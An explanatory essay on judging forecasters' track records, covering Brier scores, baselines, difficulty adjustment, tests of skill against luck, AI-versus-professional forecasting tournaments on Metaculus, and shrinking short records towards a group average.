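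Difficulty ratings are vulnerable to hindsight, since events tend to look obvious after they happen. The people who rate difficulty should rely on documents from when the prediction was made, and work separately from those who grade outcomes.

### Predictions without probabilities

Someone who writes that something "will" happen might mean 70% or 99%, and the Brier score depends heavily on which. A later study judged that about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* were accurate. Karnofsky reports that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser read the forecasts as 90–95% confident and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. At 90%, their Brier score would be about 0.45 (0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81), far worse than always saying 50%. If they meant only that each development was about as likely as not, they would score 0.25 and be quite well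 calibrated.

The probability assigned to a vague phrase can therefore determine whether forecasters appear skilled, regardless of what they knew. A better method is to score several plausible readings, such as 60%, 75% and 90% for "will probably", and report the full range of results. If the forecaster beats the baseline on every reading, the conclusion is solid. If the result depends on the reading, the record is too vague to settle the question. People who haven't seen the outcomes should choose the readings.

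The alternative is to compare the forecaster's hit rate with the baseline's, without measuring calibration. This avoids inventing numbers but treats cautious and confident remarks alike.

Bets are more informative, because the odds limit what the bettor could sensibly have believed. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning 23 out of 23 bets. That record is excellent, but it partly reflects his habit of waiting for other people to say something rash and then taking the safe side. He offered odds of 100 to 1 on one bet, so winning it proved very little about his skill.

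### Skipped questions and easy questions

A raw average score rewards people for avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove this for the Brier score, where lower is better. When an event has a true probability q, even a forecaster who knows q exactly has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 50%. If the forecaster's average so far is 0.16, which equals 0.2 × 0.8, any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% will worsen that average in expectation, so someone who cares only about the score should skip it.

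For a forecaster averaging 0.16, any forecast between 40% and 60% worsens the average whatever the outcome. A forecast of 45%, for example, scores 0.20 (0.45 squared) if the event doesn't happen and 0.30 (0.55 squared) if it does. People often most want advice on the most uncertain questions, but a forecaster protecting a good average has a reason to avoid them.

To check whether a forecaster chose easy questions, the collector can list all the questions that were available and compare the ones answered with the ones skipped. If the crowd's probabilities were mostly near 0% or 100% on the answered questions and near 50% on the others, the raw average overstates the forecaster's skill. A pundit also chooses the subjects, so there may be no list of skipped questions to check.

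### Adjusting for difficulty

The simplest adjustment is to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question on the same day. If a platform carries old forecasts forward and scores them every day, someone who updates once a month will look worse than an equally good forecaster who updates every morning, mostly because the monthly forecasts go stale. Comparing the two only on days when both made a fresh forecast removes this effect. A client who will look at the forecasts on random days may still prefer the forecaster who updates daily.

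Even this comparison is flawed, because copying the crowd's combined forecast beats the average member of the crowd. If one forecaster says 20% and another 60%, and the event happens, their scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. Someone who knows nothing and copies the middle value of 40% scores 0.36, which is better by 0.04. The copier has the same advantage if the event doesn't happen. To show any knowledge beyond the crowd's, a forecaster has to beat its combined forecast. Leaderboards that reward activity are an even worse guide to skill. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten forecasters on the platform Metaculus had been less accurate per question than the community's forecast.

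Comparing scores by subtraction also gives a forecaster little credit on questions where the crowd is confident and right. If the crowd says 5% and the event doesn't happen, even a forecaster who said 0% gains only 0.0025.

Standardised scores measure the gap between a forecaster's score and the group's average relative to how much people's scores differ on that question. The collector subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the group's average and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the group averages 0.04 on an easy question, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A forecaster who scores 0.01 is one standard deviation better than average. On a hard question, where the group averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a score of 0.30 is only half a standard deviation better, though the raw gap is larger. The result still depends on who else answered, because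 it is easier to stand out among beginners than among superforecasters.

Item response models, which Atanasov and Himmelstein's SAGE team used, can compare people who answered different questions. Such a model estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit all the results. It can even compare two people who never answered the same question, if others link them by answering both sets of questions.

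In its simplest form, for answers that are right or wrong, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3. A wrong answer is therefore much stronger evidence of low ability when a is 3. Forecasting researchers adapt the formula to probability forecasts.

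All these methods need many people to answer the same questions. That seldom happens with a lone author's predictions, so the collector has to use the baselines recorded for each item instead.

### Luu and Karnofsky on the futurists

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb's study to find out whether long-range forecasts about AI deserved to be taken seriously. In 2022, Karnofsky concluded that the futurists' records looked "fine". Asimov's seemed impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor. A few months later, Luu graded a different set of futurists from Wikipedia's list, found that none with enough clear predictions was right more than 10% of the time, and accused Karnofsky of "rounding up".

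They disagreed partly over how to combine grades. Karnofsky had also cited the grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and Luu says that Karnofsky took 12% of them to be true. That figure pools all the volunteers' grades. Pooling can mislead because the volunteers skipped questions as they pleased, and because the share of "true" votes can differ from the share of predictions that most graders called true. If one grader in eight called each prediction true, 12.5% of the votes would be "true", but no prediction would have majority support.

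Luu instead averaged the grades for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". Two other defensible rules give higher counts of "true" predictions, with six by median grade and fourteen by most common grade. Luu was right to reject the pooled figure of 12%, but it falls within the 3% to 13% range that these rules produce, so the bad method did little harm here.

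They also differed over near misses. Karnofsky grouped "weakly true" with "true" and "weakly false" with "false", while Luu argued that anything short of true is false as written. Both figures are worth reporting, because a forecast that was a year early can still help someone planning for a new technology, even though someone who bet on the date would lose. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did badly under either rule, since even on Karnofsky's count the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

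Reviewers disagree more fundamentally about baselines. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good record, and relied on how hard the predictions seemed. *Assessing Kurzweil* had argued that getting even 30% right is far better than chance, because the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions. Luu replied that bold predictions earn credit only if they come true, and that Kurzweil's successes were mostly dull. For example, Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants, electronic devices that help deaf people hear, would be widely used by 2019, which only required their use to keep growing at a steady rate.

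Luu has the better case against anyone who claims that these futurists reliably foretold specific developments. Karnofsky's main claim was weaker, that thoughtful people can sometimes make correct, non-obvious predictions decades ahead. Asimov and Clarke's results on the harder predictions support this claim if Arb's difficulty ratings and grades are sound, but Luu disputes many of the grades. Settling the matter would require comparing each prediction with what informed people expected in 1964 or 1999.

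### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the AI researcher Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI progress from 2022 to 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, said "He got it all right" and then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen.

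In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) went through the text for 2022 to 2024 and graded 35 predictions on Arb's scale.

| Year | Right | Partial or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Spicer's printed totals are eight unclear predictions and six wrong ones, but the yearly figures add up to nine and seven. Leaving out the unclear predictions raises the hit rate to 73%, and counting them as right raises it to 80%. Accuracy fell as the predictions extended further into the future, as in Tetlock's studies.

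The grading was not blind and took Spicer only about an hour. Spicer relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has also worked with Kokotajlo. Spicer thought the prediction that AI hype would begin to fade in 2024 was among the worst, but a reader thought it was exactly right. Kokotajlo had presented the story as one way things might go and gave no probabilities, so the record can't show whether he was well calibrated.

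Spicer multiplied each prediction's correctness (0 to 2) by its difficulty (1 to 5). Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Asimov 2.50, but the comparison is unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The measure also rewards wild guesses. A difficulty-1 prediction that is certain to come true scores 2 points, while a difficulty-5 guess with a 25% chance of being right scores 2.5 on average.

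Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reports that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up, while most of his political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. The technical successes included predicting chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. This record is a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo on AI capabilities but a weak one to trust him on elections. A single overall hit rate hides this difference, so a collector should score each subject separately.

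How impressive the technical hits were depends on the baseline. Kokotajlo later recalled that the scenario had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it seemed about right. The scenario was extraordinary compared with what the public expected in 2021, but it may have been close to the average view among those insiders. Kokotajlo answered that good forecasting is largely paying attention to the right things before others do and then making fairly basic extrapolations. That is a skill, and an outsider who had listened to him in 2021 would have gained a great deal. But it gives less reason to prefer him to other insiders, and his advantage over outsiders shrinks once they start watching the same trends. The insiders' reaction is also known only from his recollection, so probabilities they had written down in 2021 would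 make a much better baseline.

Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, included many more measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the forecast quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data arrived. Although they were grading their own work, they reported that the result depended on how they averaged. The original 65% estimate averaged over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

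## How to test a record against luck

Once a forecaster's record has a score and a baseline, the next step is to estimate how much of the score luck could have produced. A little algebra shows where luck enters a score and leads to a test that needs only a calculator.

### Skill and luck in a single score

Suppose an event has a true probability p, meaning that it would happen in that share of cases if history could run many times from the same point. A forecaster says q. With probability p the event happens and the squared error is (1 − q)². Otherwise the squared error is q². The expected score is therefore:

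p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every forecaster. Even someone who knew the true probability would score this much on average, because the event itself is uncertain. The forecaster's own error adds (q − p)². If the true probability p is 70% and the forecaster's estimate q is 60%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22.

Skill affects a score only through (q − p)², while luck affects it through the outcome. The forecaster in the example has an expected score of 0.22, but scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The actual score minus the expected score is (1 − 2q)(X − p), where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Here it is −0.06 or +0.14, and it averages out to zero over many such events. For someone who says 50%, 1 − 2q is zero, so luck has no effect. The further a forecast is from 50%, the more the outcome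 moves the score.

On any one question, luck usually matters far more than skill. MacKay illustrates this with events that have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A second forecaster is always 10 points off, saying 40% or 60%, and has an expected score of 0.26. The error worsens the expected score by only 0.01, but each outcome moves the second forecaster's actual score 0.10 above or below 0.26.

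To beat the perfect forecaster over 100 questions, the second forecaster must be on the right side of 50% more than 55 times. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so this requires a result about one standard deviation above average, which happens by luck about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, the second forecaster must be on the right side more than 220 times, when the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 10. The chance of that is about 2%.

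Larger errors take far fewer questions to detect, because the average penalty grows with the square of the error. A forecaster who is 20 percentage points off on the same events scores 0.04 worse per question on average, and would beat the perfect forecaster over 100 questions only about 2% of the time.

### A test for two forecasters

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so a tester can't split one person's score in this way. But p(1 − p) is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) points out that, in the long run, differences in scores therefore show who has the smaller errors. The tester still needs to know how large a difference luck could produce.

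Suppose one forecaster says 60% and another says 70%. If the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.09, so the second leads by 0.07. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.49, so the first leads by 0.13. The outcome therefore shifts the gap between their scores by 0.20, twice the difference between their forecasts. The standard deviation of a quantity that can take only two values is at most half the distance between them, so the standard deviation of the gap on this question is at most 0.10, the same as the difference between the forecasts.

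Averaging over N independent questions divides the standard deviation by √N. It follows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores is at most δ/√N, which is MacKay's rule. Here δ is the square root of the average squared difference between their forecasts. Two forecasters who agree exactly on 75 questions and differ by 20 percentage points on the other 25 have a δ of 0.10.

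With δ = 0.1 and N = 100, the standard deviation is at most 0.01. If the two were equally good, a lead of more than two standard deviations, or 0.02, would occur less than 5% of the time. The table gives the lead needed in other cases.

| Typical difference (δ) | 25 questions | 100 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

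Passing this test is good evidence of a real difference, but a forecaster who fails it may still be the better one. If one forecaster gives the true probabilities and the other is always 10 percentage points off, the expected lead is 0.01, half of what the test requires over 100 questions. On even-odds events, the better forecaster would pass only about 16% of the time.

A simulation in Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* also found that skill is hard to distinguish from luck. It compared a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts contained random errors, on events with true probabilities anywhere between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in accuracy, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests.

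MacKay's rule also overstates luck when events are very likely or very unlikely. For events with a true probability of 90%, the real standard deviation is 60% of δ/√N. A more precise method is to calculate the gap between the two scores on each question, find the standard deviation of those gaps and divide it by √N. Statisticians call this a paired t-test. With few questions, one or two huge gaps can distort the result.

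The same test can compare a forecaster with a baseline, such as the market price or the crowd's average. The tester treats the baseline as the second forecaster and checks whether the person's lead is larger than luck would explain.

If a pundit gave no probabilities, the tester can count hits. The sum of the predictions' baseline probabilities is the number of hits to expect from someone with no special insight. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum of b(1 − b), where b is each prediction's baseline probability. For example, 40 independent predictions with a baseline probability of 30% should produce 12 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A pundit could easily get 15 hits by luck, but would seldom get 20, which is nearly three standard deviations above the expected 12.

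### When questions are linked

Dividing by √N is correct only if the questions are independent, and questions about world affairs often aren't. When a ceasefire collapses, questions about troop movements, the oil price and a minister's survival may all turn out as a pessimist expected. A forecaster who was gloomier than a rival on all of them then beats that rival several times through one piece of luck.

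In the extreme case, 100 questions might form 20 groups of five, with the same forecaster winning every question in a group by the same margin. There would then be only 20 independent results. With δ = 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.01 to about 0.022, and the lead needed from 0.02 to about 0.045.

The links between questions are usually weaker than this. If each group contains m questions and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of r, the effective number of questions is N / (1 + (m − 1)r). With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions count as about 33, and the lead needed is about 0.035. The correlation is hard to estimate from a short record, so a sensible check is to group questions that obviously depend on the same events, count each group as one question, and see whether the lead still looks convincing.

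### Professionals against AI systems

These ideas apply to Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, which compare AI forecasting systems, or bots, with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

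The organisers combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, usually by taking each team's median forecast. They chose the bots by their results on questions that the professionals had not answered. Choosing the bots that did best on the 99 shared questions would have given the bot team an advantage partly due to luck.

The table shows the professionals' average lead per question. The points are on Metaculus's own scale, so they can't be compared with Brier scores. Zero means equal accuracy. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true leads reasonably consistent with each result.

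| Season | Professionals' lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead was only 0.26 points. The p-value (unrelated to the true probability p used above) was 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. The summer result therefore gives almost no reason to think that the professionals were better.

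The result also doesn't show that the teams were equal. A p-value of 0.935 for a lead of 0.26 implies a confidence interval of roughly six points on either side, so the professionals could really have been several points better or worse. People often misread such a p-value as a 93.5% chance that the teams were equal. Metaculus similarly warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

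The summer result makes a lead as large as the 20 points of mid-2025 very unlikely. The lead had already fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026, and the confidence intervals for the two seasons are far apart, so luck is a poor explanation for that drop. The bots probably improved a great deal, although the questions also differed between seasons. The further fall from 1.25 to 0.26 points could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

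Judging each season separately by its statistical significance would be misleading. The professionals' lead over the bots was not significant in late 2024, but it was in the seasons before and after. Metaculus notes that a constant lead of 15 points would fit all four of the earlier results, so the change in significance does not show that the bots caught up and then fell behind again.

The result also depends on the measure. In spring 2026 the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a count this one-sided would have occurred less than 1% of the time. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the averages were nearly equal. Which team is more useful depends on whether a client cares more about being slightly better most of the time or about avoiding large errors.

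### Picking a winner from many

A two-forecaster test assumes that the tester chose the forecasters before seeing their scores. But people usually notice a forecaster because of a good record, which brings back the superchimp problem.

Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no calls by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so about one person will have a perfect record. There are ten ways to get exactly nine right, so about eleven people will get at least nine. Somebody who hears about only one of these eleven may wrongly conclude that the person has skill, because any given coin tosser has only about a 1% chance of doing so well.

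A simple correction is to multiply that chance by the number of people who could have attracted attention in the same way. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% among 1,000 people, a record must have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of arising by luck. Calling fifteen fair coin tosses in a row correctly meets this standard, but calling fourteen does not. The correction is hard to apply outside tournaments because nobody knows how many people tried, since the unsuccessful ones rarely advertise their records.

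Luck can also decide who leads a short contest with many entrants. Sempere and Lawsen warn that with 200 forecasters and ten questions, the top three may owe their places as much to luck as to skill. Metaculus ranks bots by total score rather than average score partly for this reason. In the spring 2026 tournament, two bots had averages high enough for the top five, but one had answered only 51 of the 297 questions and the other 137.

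Asking more questions does not always separate skill from luck. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 300 people and 100 questions. The true probabilities were 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each level. The best contestant always gave the true probability, the worst was typically off by 30 percentage points, and the rest were spread evenly between them. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points was equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low on each question.

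In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose typical error was five points smaller than a rival's scored better about three times out of four, and one whose error was ten points smaller did so about nine times out of ten. But in the full contest, the very best forecasters never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate person.

Aldous explains that the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters err in different directions and do worse on average, but there are so many of them that a few will, by luck, err towards the actual outcome on most questions.

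The arithmetic is simplest if all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. The table shows the expected scores of contestants at different ranks, and their scores with two standard deviations of good luck.

| Rank in accuracy | Typical error | Expected score | Score with good luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 points | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 50th | 5 points | 0.253 | 0.243 |
| 100th | 10 points | 0.260 | 0.240 |
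| 200th | 20 points | 0.290 | 0.250 |
| 300th | 30 points | 0.340 | 0.280 |

Doubling a contestant's typical error doubles the effect of luck but quadruples the penalty for the error. The possible gain from luck is therefore larger than the penalty when errors are small, but not when they are large. As a result, a moderately inaccurate forecaster has the best chance of an exceptional score.

The result depends on the best contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, so that typical errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters were more likely to win. Even then, the very best won less often than most people would guess.

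Aldous also acknowledges that the simulation assumes forecasters' errors are independent, while real forecasters' errors are not. People read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts vary less and there may be fewer chances for a mediocre forecaster to get exceptionally lucky. In another version of the simulation, half of the contestants overestimated every probability and half underestimated every one. The most accurate contestants tended to win when about as many events happened as expected, but biased contestants did better when unusually many or few happened.

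A study of a real contest avoids part of this problem. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues, 2020) describes an online competition in which 57 participants gave probabilities for all 64 matches. A statistical model came first. The researchers then treated the model's probabilities as the true ones, simulated the tournament's results 100,000 times and scored everyone's actual forecasts against the simulated results. Using the actual forecasts preserved any errors the participants had in common.

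Although the model's probabilities were now the true ones, it won only 28% of the simulated contests. It still won far more often than the actual runner-up, which won 5%, so the best forecaster was not kept from winning as it was in Aldous's simulation. By repeating matches to create longer contests, the researchers estimated that the model would need about 576 matches to have a 95% chance of winning. When they instead treated the third-placed entry's probabilities as true, that entry needed about 1,024.

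The same competition shows the danger of following the current leader. Inácio and colleagues tested a strategy of copying whoever was in first place before each match, and it came 40th out of 71 entries. Averaging the forecasts of the top five came 23rd, averaging the top twenty came 17th, and averaging everybody tied for 12th. Including more people reduced the damage from choosing someone who had only been lucky so far.

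Prizes can make winning an even weaker sign of skill. If only first place counts, a contestant who is behind near the end has a reason to exaggerate. MacKay gives the example of someone who believes a team has a 55% chance but says 100%, hoping to overtake the leader. The leader has a reason to be cautious. When MacKay was ahead with a few matches to go in the 2010 World Cup contest, he protected his lead by giving more cautious probabilities than he believed. Someone judging a contest winner should check whether the winner's forecasts became much bolder or more cautious towards the end.

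### What a second set of questions adds

The best protection against picking a lucky winner is to name the promising forecasters and then score them on new questions. If the eleven coin tossers who got at least nine right make ten new calls, the chance that any of them gets at least nine right again is only about 11%.

A second round is especially useful when skill is rare. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people are skilled and make the right call 80% of the time, while the other 980 toss coins. After ten calls, about 18 people will have at least nine right, but only seven or eight of them will be skilled. On ten new calls, about three of those skilled people will get at least nine right again, and probably none of the coin tossers will, so almost everyone who succeeds twice is skilled.

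In the same example, requiring two excellent scores would eliminate about 17 of the 20 skilled people. A tester who wants to keep good forecasters as well as avoid bad ones should combine the scores from both rounds, adjusting for the selection in the first, instead of eliminating anyone with an ordinary second round.

The second test also needs a much smaller correction for the number of candidates, because it has to account for only the 18 people who reached the second round, not the original 1,000. Even if the whole record already exists, the tester can choose people by their earlier forecasts and score them on later ones, as long as nobody looked at the later results when choosing.

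The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters largely passed this kind of test, and more recent data show a similar pattern. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of predicting who would be accurate in a forecasting season, including scores for the quality of people's written reasoning. Accuracy in the previous season was the best predictor, whether the researchers included people with hardly any earlier forecasts or only those with at least ten.

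Many of the leaders can change even when skill persists. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with about fifty questions. Partway through the summer 2026 contest, four of the spring's top ten (two humans and two AI systems) were in the top ten again, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In a field of 200 equally good entrants, an average of only 0.5 of the top ten would repeat by luck, so four would suggest skill. The other six spring leaders were outside the top ten at that point.

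### Why a few dozen questions can be enough, and hundreds too few

The number of questions needed to tell forecasters apart depends on how much they differ in skill. In the SAGE team's data, a record of about 20 questions already predicted later accuracy better than psychological tests did. But Inácio and colleagues concluded that separating two very good forecasters takes hundreds of matches.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), an analysis of the SAGE data, uses a standard model in which an observed score is true skill plus error. Scoring forecasters on more questions reduces the error but doesn't change the differences in skill. In a crowd of mixed skill those differences are large, so the error doesn't have to shrink much before they become visible.

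Aldous's 300 contestants are a crowd of this kind, with typical errors from 0 to 30 points. On even-odds events, differences in skill give their expected scores a standard deviation of about 0.027. Luck typically shifts the score on a single question by about 0.17, but shifts the average over 42 questions by only about 0.027. Skill and luck then account for about equal shares of the variation in average scores. Forty-two questions are therefore enough to separate most of the good forecasters from most of the bad ones, but too few to rank them accurately.

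The next table applies the two-forecaster test to pairs from the same crowd. It shows how many even-odds questions it takes for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach two standard deviations, if the two forecasters' errors are independent. At that point, the better forecaster will be ahead about 98% of the time.

| Typical errors of the two forecasters | Expected lead | Questions needed |
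|---|---|---|
| 5 and 30 points | 0.0875 | 48 |
| 10 and 20 points | 0.0300 | 222 |
| 5 and 10 points | 0.0075 | 889 |

A few dozen questions are therefore enough to tell a good forecaster from a very bad one, but telling two good forecasters apart may take nearly a thousand. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* suggests about 100 questions to reliably distinguish accurate forecasters from people who made some lucky guesses. That is reasonable for a typical difference in ability, but too few to separate first place from second in a strong field.

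Bad forecasters are also easier to identify than excellent ones. On the same question, increasing an error from 20 to 30 points adds 0.05 to the expected score, while increasing it from 0 to 10 points adds only 0.01. This may partly explain why short tests are better at identifying weak forecasters. The paper *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that its one-hour test explains 75% of the differences in people's forecasting accuracy. Telling the Future notes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than at identifying the best.

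One reader of Metaculus's simulation asked whether it matters which of two forecasters is better if 100 questions can't separate them. The author replied that being consistently off by 10 percentage points does matter. A small difference in accuracy will rarely change many decisions, but it can change one that depends on whether a risk is 5% or 15%, such as whether to buy expensive insurance.

Someone with two good forecasters can often average their probabilities instead of choosing between them. If their typical errors are 5 and 10 points and are independent, the average will typically be off by about 5.6 points. That is almost as accurate as the better forecaster, and it doesn't take hundreds of questions to find out who is better. Averaging helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes.

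## How much scrutiny different records deserve

People often apply the dartboard critique selectively. A critic might dismiss an economist's four correct calls out of five as luck, then argue that nobody should listen to a rival who got four out of five wrong. But if five calls are too few to show that the economist is good, they are also too few to show that the rival is bad. If the critic counts the rival's misses as evidence, the economist's hits should count too.

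A critic who distrusts all predictions and so expects things to stay as they are is also making a forecast. "No change" is often a good forecast, but it can be as overconfident as any other. If one sceptic always gives change a 1% chance and another always gives it 10%, the first gets the better Brier score only if change happens in fewer than 5.5% of cases.

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu checked the predictions of a well-known critic of the AI industry. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% that year and 22% again in 2025, when it reached $201 billion. A defender who says the decline may still come, because Zitron gave no deadline, should accept the same excuse from AI optimists whose dates have slipped.

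Judging forecasters consistently means using the same rules for everyone about which predictions count, which baseline to use and how much to allow for luck. The verdicts can still differ. A person who has beaten a hard baseline on 150 questions has earned more trust than one who has beaten it on five, and applying the same rules to both can show how much more.

### How much of a score to believe

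That rule is shrinkage, which moves an estimate of someone's skill from the observed score towards the group average, by more when the record is short:

estimated skill = group average + n/(n + k) × (observed score − group average)

Here n is the number of questions, and k is the number at which the person's record and the group average deserve equal weight. If k is 20, someone who has answered 20 questions keeps half of their observed lead, and someone who has answered 60 keeps three-quarters.

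The formula follows from treating an observed score as skill plus luck. Let S be the variance of true skill within the group, and L the variance that luck adds to a score on one question. Averaging over n independent questions reduces the variance from luck to L/n. Skill then accounts for S/(S + L/n) of the variance in scores, or n/(n + L/S). So k is L/S, the ratio of the variance from luck on one question to the variance in skill.

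That share is also the reliability, so we can estimate k from a published reliability. The Good Judgment Project's solo forecasters had a reliability of 0.74 between two halves of about 56 questions each. Solving 56/(56 + k) = 0.74 gives a k of about 20. This is only an illustration, because people answered very different numbers of questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite an earlier analysis of the same group that counted about 21.5 questions in each half and found a reliability of 0.75, which would make k about 7.

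The value of k is higher where luck matters more or where people differ less in skill. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the correlations between earlier and later questions imply a k of about 12 for the volunteers and 23 for the paid workers. In Aldous's simulated crowd, k would be about 42 on even-odds events. For fund managers, k is better measured in years than in questions. If differences in skill have a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points a year and luck has one of 6 points, k is about 23 years. A manager who beat the benchmark by 4% a year for nine years should expect to beat it by about 1.1% a year in future, before fees, assuming the average manager adds nothing.

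In the formula, n is the number of independent results, so ten linked questions should count as fewer than ten. The group should include everyone who tried, not just the people who became known for being right. If it does, the formula needs no further correction for picking the top scorer, because it already moves extreme scores toward the group average.

### Four forecasters compared

The table applies a k of 20 to four people from the same group. Scores show how far each person is from the group average, in standard deviations of true skill, and positive scores are better than average. The last column assumes that skill and luck both follow bell curves.

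| Observed score | Questions | Estimated skill | Remaining uncertainty | Chance of being better than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 5 | +0.30 | 0.89 | 63% |
| +0.8 | 150 | +0.71 | 0.34 | 98% |
| −1.5 | 5 | −0.30 | 0.89 | 37% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |

The newcomer has the highest score, +1.5, but the estimated skill of the forecaster with +0.8 is more than twice as high. Five questions have removed only about a tenth of the uncertainty about the newcomer's skill. There is still about a one in three chance that the newcomer is the better of the two, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them or their short record.

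On a routine question, a client can reasonably use the 150-question forecaster's probability without redoing the work. The client should mainly check whether the new question resembles the old ones and whether the forecaster still puts in the same effort. The newcomer with +1.5 is worth listening to, but the client should ask for the reasoning and compare the forecast with a baseline before relying on it.

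The forecaster with −1.5 needs nearly the same checks. A client who had to choose between the two newcomers with no other information should choose the one with the better score, but it is too early to ignore the other. The client would learn much more about both from another twenty or thirty questions.

Someone with no record gets an estimate of zero, the group average, because nothing is yet known that distinguishes them from the rest of the group. This is better than the estimate for the person with −1.5. Treating a missing record as a good one would be just as wrong as treating it as a bad one, which would penalise newcomers and people whose work never produces scored forecasts.

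The choice of group therefore matters a lot when there is no record. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review includes some findings that could help improve on a plain average. Among solo forecasters, scores on reasoning tests correlated at 0.27 with accuracy, while having an advanced degree had almost no correlation with it. People's ratings of their own expertise were consistent, with a reliability of 0.97, but their correlation with accuracy was 0.00. In Tetlock's data, fame correlated at 0.33 with overconfidence, so the initial estimate of a famous pundit's accuracy, without a record, should probably be slightly below that of the average expert.

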